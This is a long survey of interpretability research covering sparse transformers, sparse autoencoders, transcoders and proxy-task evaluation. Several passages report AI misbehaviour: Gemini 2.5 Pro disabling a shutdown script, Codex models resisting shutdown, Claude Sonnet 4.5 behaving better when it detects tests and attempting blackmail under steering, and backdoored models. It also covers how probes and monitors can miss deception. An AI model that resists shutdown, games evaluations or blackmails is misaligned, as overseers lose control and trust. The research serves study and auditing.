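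In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. In the post announcing the paper, leogao (2025) says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition.

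### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient and still work differently once the rest of the network is frozen. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for such differences in two-layer models trained on short stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, largely held up. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage can't come only from counting edges, though the models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

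Four further tests suggested that the circuits were misleading:

- **A nonsense task.** The circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name when predicting the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only nodes that respond strongly to names.
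- **Changed roles.** One node responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the original model was right 81% of the time.

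The nonsense task is the most worrying of these, because the model never learned it. Choosing which of thousands of nodes to switch off is itself a kind of training, and it can produce behaviour that the model didn't have. Drori traced part of the problem to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, this step amplifies the remainder, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Fixing the scale at its original value produced much larger circuits, but behaviour on new inputs improved in one model and worsened in another.

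The two studies removed nodes differently. Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that freezing them at their average values would have been more faithful. Freezing them would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter who seems to belong to the original team was surprised, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but called the evidence on changed roles "very crisp".

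Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which any irrelevant node can take any value it has on other texts. They defended replacing removed nodes with their average values, arguing that abnormal activations should damage performance much more often than they improve it. That may be true of removals chosen at random, but pruning searches for the ones that improve performance. Another commenter had seen similar effects with parameter decomposition and proposed letting an adversary choose what to remove.

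Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Nobody has shown whether sparse models keep their advantage when a more faithful method extracts the circuits.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse training is to avoid pruning altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight from an otherwise intact model and record where its predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is import or from". To test a rule, they run the model with the weight present only where the rule applies:

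recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also calculate the inverse, which is the recovery when the weight is kept only where the rule does not apply. A rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply reduces the rise to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

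Each weight's rule was chosen as the best of 100 candidates and then tested on new text. The table's last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, about 99% sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, about 98% sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

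*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the study, reports the looser rates. The stricter rates are more informative because repeated testing removed most of the dense models' successes. Rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Part of the difference may come from how much each weight matters. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one usually has an effect too small to measure easily. A failed rule in a dense model therefore doesn't prove that the weight has no clear role. Giving each weight a larger effect is part of what sparse training is meant to do, but even among the sparse models' most influential weights, only about a quarter passed reliably.

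Some of the failures may come from the rules, which refer to nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For one neuron that responds to numbers, the rules for its nine input weights included separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. A label such as "detects digits" would leave out these distinctions.

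### Keeping exactly K neurons active

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK is the rule that some sparse autoencoders use, applied here to the model's own neurons. Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 are active on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to find such a sum after training, but here it is exact by construction.

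In a detection test like that of Tigges and colleagues, run on 100 neurons, the language model was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with equal loss and 1,024 neurons per layer. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 66.7%, so having more neurons explains little of the improvement.

This kind of sparsity also seems to require a fairly modest increase in width. Across 35 models of different widths, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times wider to reach the same loss. But all the models were tiny and trained on children's stories, and most of their neurons track simple patterns of words and plot. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons in ordinary models are as sparse a set of parts as autoencoder latents, so it's unclear how much training for sparsity would add at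 larger scales.

The circuits were also small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model did. Removing those neurons cut the probability to 20% of the full model's. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach 95%, with a median of 12. Korznikov and colleagues searched for each circuit on a single prompt and set all the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objections may apply here too.

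A model with known parts is useful for testing other methods. Transcoders recovered this model's neuron directions with an average similarity of 0.71 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts with expressions of time. This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that ordinary dense models get theirs this way, because the researchers supplied the sparse layer that the dense one had to compress.

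### Making a trained network sparse

If sparse weights were enough to simplify a network, engineers could train a dense model as usual and then delete its least important weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tried this on vision transformers, which classify images. Deleting 70% of the weights, followed by brief retraining, lowered accuracy by a few points, and deleting 90% lowered it by about twenty.

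The remaining weights did fall into more separate clusters. Zhang's measure of this rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits for recognising particular classes of image did not use fewer nodes. They averaged about 11,100 of the 74,160 nodes (15.0%) in the dense model, and about 420 to 620 more nodes in the main pruned models. The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

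Zhang addressed several of Drori's objections by training the circuits to match the model's own decisions, limiting the amplification from normalisation, and comparing circuits that matched their models equally well. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense ones. A separate test suggests that the dense circuits identify weights the model relies on. Pruning 70% of the weights without retraining reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

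These results show that the number of weights is a poor measure of how simple a decision is, which is a reason for caution about the 16-fold figure. They don't refute the case for sparse training. Zhang suggests that training under a limit on weights can shape a network's calculations to fit that limit, while pruning afterwards removes weights from calculations that formed without it. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

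Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success with already trained networks by creating new parts. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a part that reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. When they replaced one MLP matrix at a time, in models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits needed fewer connections and fewer parts than circuits from transcoders or a modified version of VPD, and their method used less than 1% as much data. So at least some of the benefit of sparse connections may be available without sparse training.

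To connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse transformer alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of quote type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

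Sparse models would reveal more about dense ones if both kinds learned the same circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. When they compared the ten most important attention heads, the overlap was high, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random, so the apparent agreement came largely from the original tie-breaking rule. Even with low overlap, the two models could use the same method, carrying out the same steps in different heads.

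## The case for judging a decomposition by what it lets people do

Researchers have defended all of these approaches mostly with scores computed from the decomposition itself, such as the error it leaves, the number of parts in use or the size of its circuits. These scores don't measure what the decomposition lets people do with the network. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that researchers can't be sure they are making progress unless they get measurably better at some useful real-world task.

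People who take this view choose between decompositions by how well each one helps people do tasks, and many expect the best parts to depend on the task. In the cat and car example, someone looking for pictures of cats needs the number a. Someone who only wants to discard pictures with neither a cat nor a car can use u alone, because u is zero for those pictures and positive for all others. With a and b, they would have to check both numbers.

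### Google DeepMind's change of course

The fullest statement of the practical case is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025. The team had been aiming for complete reverse engineering, a full account of how a network computes its outputs. It now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of future AI, and measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models. For example, if the goal were to stop future models from behaving better whenever they detect that they are being tested, the proxy task would be to suppress that behavior in a current model that already shows it.

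Disappointing results were one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower error at a given sparsity, but couldn't say how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would let people do. The errors show no sign of disappearing, and they don't seem to be just noise, because larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones miss. Experiments that remove part of a network are also hard to interpret, because the remaining parts tend to compensate.

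Recent models also show behaviour that matters for safety and that earlier models lacked, such as recognising when they are being tested. This behaviour appears over long chains of reasoning and many actions, where most existing interpretability methods work poorly. The team thinks artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it prefers work that will be useful soon.

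*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They built this steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and latents from sparse autoencoders did no better.

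If the vector also represented ideas about misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour that the subtraction seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but lists it as something researchers have to check.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, and sometimes these don't involve the network's internals at all. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. From its written reasoning, it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

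### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

An earlier project by the same team had already produced negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which reads the whole activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

where w and b come from training on labelled examples. The alternative was a sparse probe, which computes a similar score from only k of an autoencoder's latents. The researchers expected the linear probe to win on familiar data and the sparse probe to win on unfamiliar data, because a detector that can use only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

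They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections, with new jailbreaks and innocent requests.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Sparse probes using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

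Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations to see whether the autoencoders were losing relevant information. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than a probe on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

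The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the original autoencoder lowers the probe's score to about 0.95. The probe then ranks about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 before, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of this increase.

The result doesn't show that the dictionaries misdescribe the model. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, a linear probe could beat even a perfect dictionary by combining many of them. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that a perfect dictionary should have won. But people who want to monitor a model need concepts like harmful intent, so the dictionaries' failure to supply this one is a practical drawback whatever the reason.

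One negative result could reflect a badly chosen task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested many more datasets under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, unreliable labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, ordinary linear probes did better under all four. Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at removing knowledge from models. However, they had a slight advantage in an Anthropic study of requests related to biological misuse, and another study found them better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

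Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. In an early version of the harmful-request data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. That probably helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the latents. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

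Researchers have also used dictionaries to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with the latents that encode this could make a model invent answers to questions it would otherwise decline, or decline questions it could answer. Google DeepMind concludes that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that people who already know what they are looking for should collect labelled examples instead. This supports both sides of the earlier dispute over whether small detectors for chosen concepts could replace large dictionaries.

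### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find monosemantic parts, which have one meaning each. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that the field uses at least five tests of whether a part has one meaning, and that the same part can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found is an example. Without a practical task, it may therefore be hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has succeeded.

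| Test of a single meaning | The "John" neuron |
|---|---|
| It responds to a coherent set of inputs | Fails, since a password-cracking tool and a Gospel have little in common |
| It reliably detects one concept | Unclear, since it may not respond every time "John" is relevant |
| A short description covers its behaviour | Passes for its effect, but not for when it responds |
| It has one causal role | Passes in the known examples |
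| Splitting it further would not help | Depends on what someone wants to explain |

The last row depends on whether someone wants to predict when the neuron will be active or to know what it does to the output. Treating its responses to the password tool and to the Gospel separately would help only with the first.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* attributes much of the disagreement to treating all five tests as definitions, when some supply only inconclusive evidence and others describe what makes a part easy for people to understand. Its definition keeps two conditions: the part must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Tigges and colleagues similarly note that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what someone counts as one concept.

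This argument only partly supports the practical view. Someone has to choose the level of detail, and the right choice presumably depends on what the explanation is for. But people's needs don't change whether a variable matters causally in the network.

A similar question arises for brains. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things people may mean when they say an internal state represents something. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple weighted sum of those signals can't extract it. Later stages of processing reformat the information so that a weighted sum can extract it. Whether information is useful depends on the goal. The texture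 of a maze's walls matters to a rat that wants to climb out, but not to one following the corridors to food.

Baker and colleagues are writing about use by the animal or machine itself, but the idea of a usable format also applies to people who study a network. A complete list of its weights, for example, is not in a format they can use. The best format depends on the user. The network's next layer can use either format, because a weighted sum can recover "cat" from u and v as easily as from a and b. A person who inspects one number at a time can find cats only in a and b.

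A linear probe may detect harmful requests from information that the model's later layers don't use. That doesn't make the probe a worse alarm, but an engineer who tried to change the model's behaviour by editing activations along the same direction might see no effect.

### Editing, steering and auditing

If splitting a network's weights reveals its working parts, an engineer should be able to change one part and predict the result. Braun and colleagues tried this by hand-editing one VPD subcomponent of their small language model to change its emoticon predictions. They compared the edit with adapters, which are small additions to the weights that engineers train on examples of the behaviour they want. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures of side effects, while those trained on 10 examples did better on one measure and worse on the other.

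The hand edit did about as well as training an adapter on a handful of examples, and worse than training one on many. That is a modest result for a method that needs so much training, although the same decomposition could serve for many edits. Braun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They chose the change because of what they understood about the subcomponent, and it had the effect they intended. Someone who trains an adapter learns that the behaviour has changed, but not which part of the original calculation produced it.

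Neurons take far fewer resources to try, and they need no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them, automated descriptions and lists of words that the neurons promote. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the choice. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained vectors.

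The pattern is similar for sparse autoencoders. Methods that use labelled examples usually perform better when those are available, and parts that people can read are more attractive without them. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't show whether neurons or latents are better.

Auditing is a better test of what readable parts can add, because an auditor does not know what to label. Shone and Dunlap took retrained models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the retrained models had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

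The practical standard can also favour methods that don't produce parts at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This is an advantage because in some earlier auditing exercises, a good search of the training data could reveal the answer.

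Anthropic also used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. However, the training directly rewards descriptions for letting the second model rebuild the activation, not for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. A decomposition into parts makes this tracing possible, which may matter more to someone who wants to understand a mechanism than to someone who wants leads to investigate.

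### When a tool works for the wrong reason

Researchers who still want full reverse engineering reply that a tool can succeed at current tasks without correctly describing the mechanism, and may then fail on new inputs. The question-mark latent is a simple example. Before Smith and colleagues corrected their data, a detector could have scored well by treating every question as harmless, but it would have missed any harmful request phrased as a question.

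Engineers usually check whether "unlearning" has removed dangerous knowledge from a model by testing whether it can still answer questions on the subject. When Shone and Dunlap examined models that were supposed to have forgotten facts useful for cyberattacks, most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The models did worse on the benchmark, so by that measure the methods had succeeded. Finding the problem required looking inside the models, which is a good argument for interpretability, but also an argument against relying on a single task score.

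Success at one task may not carry over even to a closely related one. Anthropic reported that simple probes, built from a few general questions, could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built probe directions from six of those questions and steered 16 models along them to try to switch off their backdoors. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger.

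They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers. So a practical test, like reconstruction error, can fail to measure what people care about.

testingthewaters points out that the field began with a larger ambition. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared reverse engineering a transformer to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that it might even help people to anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist. It is hard to design a proxy task for a problem that nobody has thought of, and this is perhaps the best reason to want parts that are right about the mechanism as well as useful.

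The Google DeepMind team accepts that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, it says a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways a method could pass a test without achieving the real goal, and to use tasks that require understanding, such as uncovering a goal that another team has hidden in a model or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a bad behaviour. It would also welcome a complicated method from reverse engineering if it did better than simple ones on such tasks.

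The harmful-request experiment gives some support to this answer. The sparse probes were expected to generalise better because people could understand their parts, but the linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. Readable parts evidently don't guarantee that a probe will work on new inputs. However, the researchers chose those prompts themselves, so the test is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

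*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection. It argues that interpretability methods take extra work to look inside a model and must then compete with methods that skip that work. If researchers keep only the methods that win, they will select for good scores and may discard work that produces understanding but no immediate gain. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said beforehand how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

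Google DeepMind concedes that the first commenter's worry might be justified, and reports that its team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. It also describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses tasks differently, exploring freely and mostly saving objective tests for the end. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began because the team was curious what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. The more revealing steering vectors made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Several others stopped it from mentioning tests but did not have this effect, and a score based only on whether the model mentioned tests would have rated them all as successes.

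## Do matching outputs show matching internal steps?

A tool can succeed for the wrong reason because there is usually more than one way to compute the same thing. One program might sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, while another might swap neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order until the whole list is sorted. Both return the same result for any list, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs.

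The difference matters to anyone editing the program, since a new rule for swapping neighbouring items has no effect in a program that never swaps them. It also matters when two methods agree only on familiar inputs. A pupil who has memorised the times tables up to 12 and a pupil who can multiply will give the same answers until a teacher asks for 13 × 14. A decomposition that correctly identifies a network's steps should help people predict such failures.

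In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six methods by hand, so they knew in advance which one each model used. Four methods were based on sorting the list and two on counting duplicates, and they generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their accuracy was almost no help in telling which method a model used.

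Sun and Toneva learned much more from the activations. For each pair of methods, they checked whether a model's activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of a model using the other method. They scored each pair from 0, if the model's own variants were always closer, to 1, if they were closer only half the time, as expected by chance. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

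They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models complete these with different circuits. The score averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The test can therefore detect differences in method that don't show in the outputs, but it doesn't show what either method is.

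### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Transcoders are meant to identify the method, and they are trained to match a network's activations as well as its outputs. Even so, they can get the steps wrong. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs 1 if a differs from b and c also differs from d. Otherwise it outputs 0. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

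e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The cross-layer transcoder they trained reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Latents in the first layer wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each recognised one of the four combinations of inputs for which the answer is 1. Latents like these could take the following form:

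t₁ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), t₂ = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

t₃ = ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3), t₄ = ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each of these is 1 for one combination and 0 for the other 15, so adding them up gives the right answer in one step. The table covers all 16 combinations.

| Inputs | Combinations | e + f | g + h | Network's answer, i | t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b, c = d | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
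| a ≠ b, c = d | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = b, c ≠ d | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a ≠ b, c ≠ d | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions can give different outputs on new inputs. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network computes e = 2 and outputs 1, while the one-step version outputs 0. They also predict different effects from editing e. Suppose a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Setting e to zero changes the network's output from 1 to 0, but the one-step version computes the output directly from the inputs, so it predicts no change.

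The training objective favors this rewriting. When the answer is 1, a single first-layer latent can write to both layers, whereas following the network's own steps takes at least one active latent in each. Writing to extra layers also adds little to the penalty. In one common design, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the directions a latent writes along. Joining four directions of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is only twice that for writing to one. Transcoders that could write only to their own layer recovered both steps.

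Real language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders did not. The two kinds also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true steps here, so the cross-layer account could still be right. Exactly matching the model's output on a single prompt would not show which account is correct, because circuit tracing gets that match by adding the transcoder's errors back.

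### A latent for one repeated input

Single-layer transcoders may deserve more trust because they have to match the network after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Olah (2025) makes this argument in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* but also shows that it can fail.

Olah's network has one layer, which replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It does this with two neurons per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained on random lists, a transcoder found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single list, p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional latent that responds to p and writes p:

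y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are learned numbers. If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, then p·x is 3 when the input is p, so the latent's activation is 1 and its output is correct. It replaces three latents with one, which is what a penalty on active latents rewards. Yet the network itself does nothing special with p.

The error becomes visible if the input changes slightly. When the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs are 1.1, 1 and 1. The memorised latent in the example would produce 1.1 in all three places, as though each output depended on all three inputs.

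Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. It compares the layer's Jacobian (its table of responses to small changes) with the transcoder's, and adds a penalty for any mismatch. Comparing whole tables would take too much computation, so the method checks random directions v:

penalty = K × average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

where K is a constant. In the toy network, this eliminated the memorised latent, though some of the others still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

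Matching the Jacobian has its own weaknesses. A transcoder could do it using latents that have large weights but are barely active, which incur little sparsity penalty. Also, if the original model uses superposition, some of its small responses are side effects of features sharing neurons, and a good transcoder should not copy them. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

It is not known how often transcoders memorise inputs in this way. In the toy network, memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Few texts make up 5% of a language model's training data, but software licences and other standard passages recur, and transcoders are normally trained with a sparsity penalty. Language models also memorise some passages, so a latent for a single passage is not necessarily a mistake.

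### Two networks that draw the same skull

Trained networks can also produce the same outputs through different steps. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that generate the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, which makes the intermediate steps easy to inspect.

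One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary program altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues made the other by training the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull using gradient descent. Nearly all of the evolved network's neurons show symmetrical patterns from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, only the final output is symmetrical, and the neurons before it show an irregular patchwork.

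The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights adjusted the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, and the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in meaningless ways. The paper shows the best examples from both networks, but Kumar and colleagues published the full set.

The trained network's organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. Someone who saw only the picture might reasonably guess that one mechanism draws both halves, which would be a good explanation of the evolved network but false for the trained one. A very tidy decomposition of an untidy network may therefore be a reason for suspicion.

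The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one along other axes, as the cat and car layer is when someone rotates u and v back into a and b. Kumar and colleagues tried other axes found by a standard statistical method. They also moved all the weights together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. These results make the objection much less likely to be right, though they can't exclude every set of axes.

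Later work has mostly disputed how general the result is. Kumar and colleagues didn't claim that gradient descent must always have this effect. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which it is weaker. When they kept the evolved network's pattern of connections and retrained most of its weights, many neurons became symmetrical. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. In one case this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left more orderly neurons. The depth that gave the best results varied from picture to picture.

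Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight in turn and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same subject, such as a skull. No weights passed this test in networks pruned by three standard methods, but at least 5% passed in networks pruned by the new method. However, a weight that has almost no effect on the picture would also pass, so the score can't distinguish meaningful weights from irrelevant ones.

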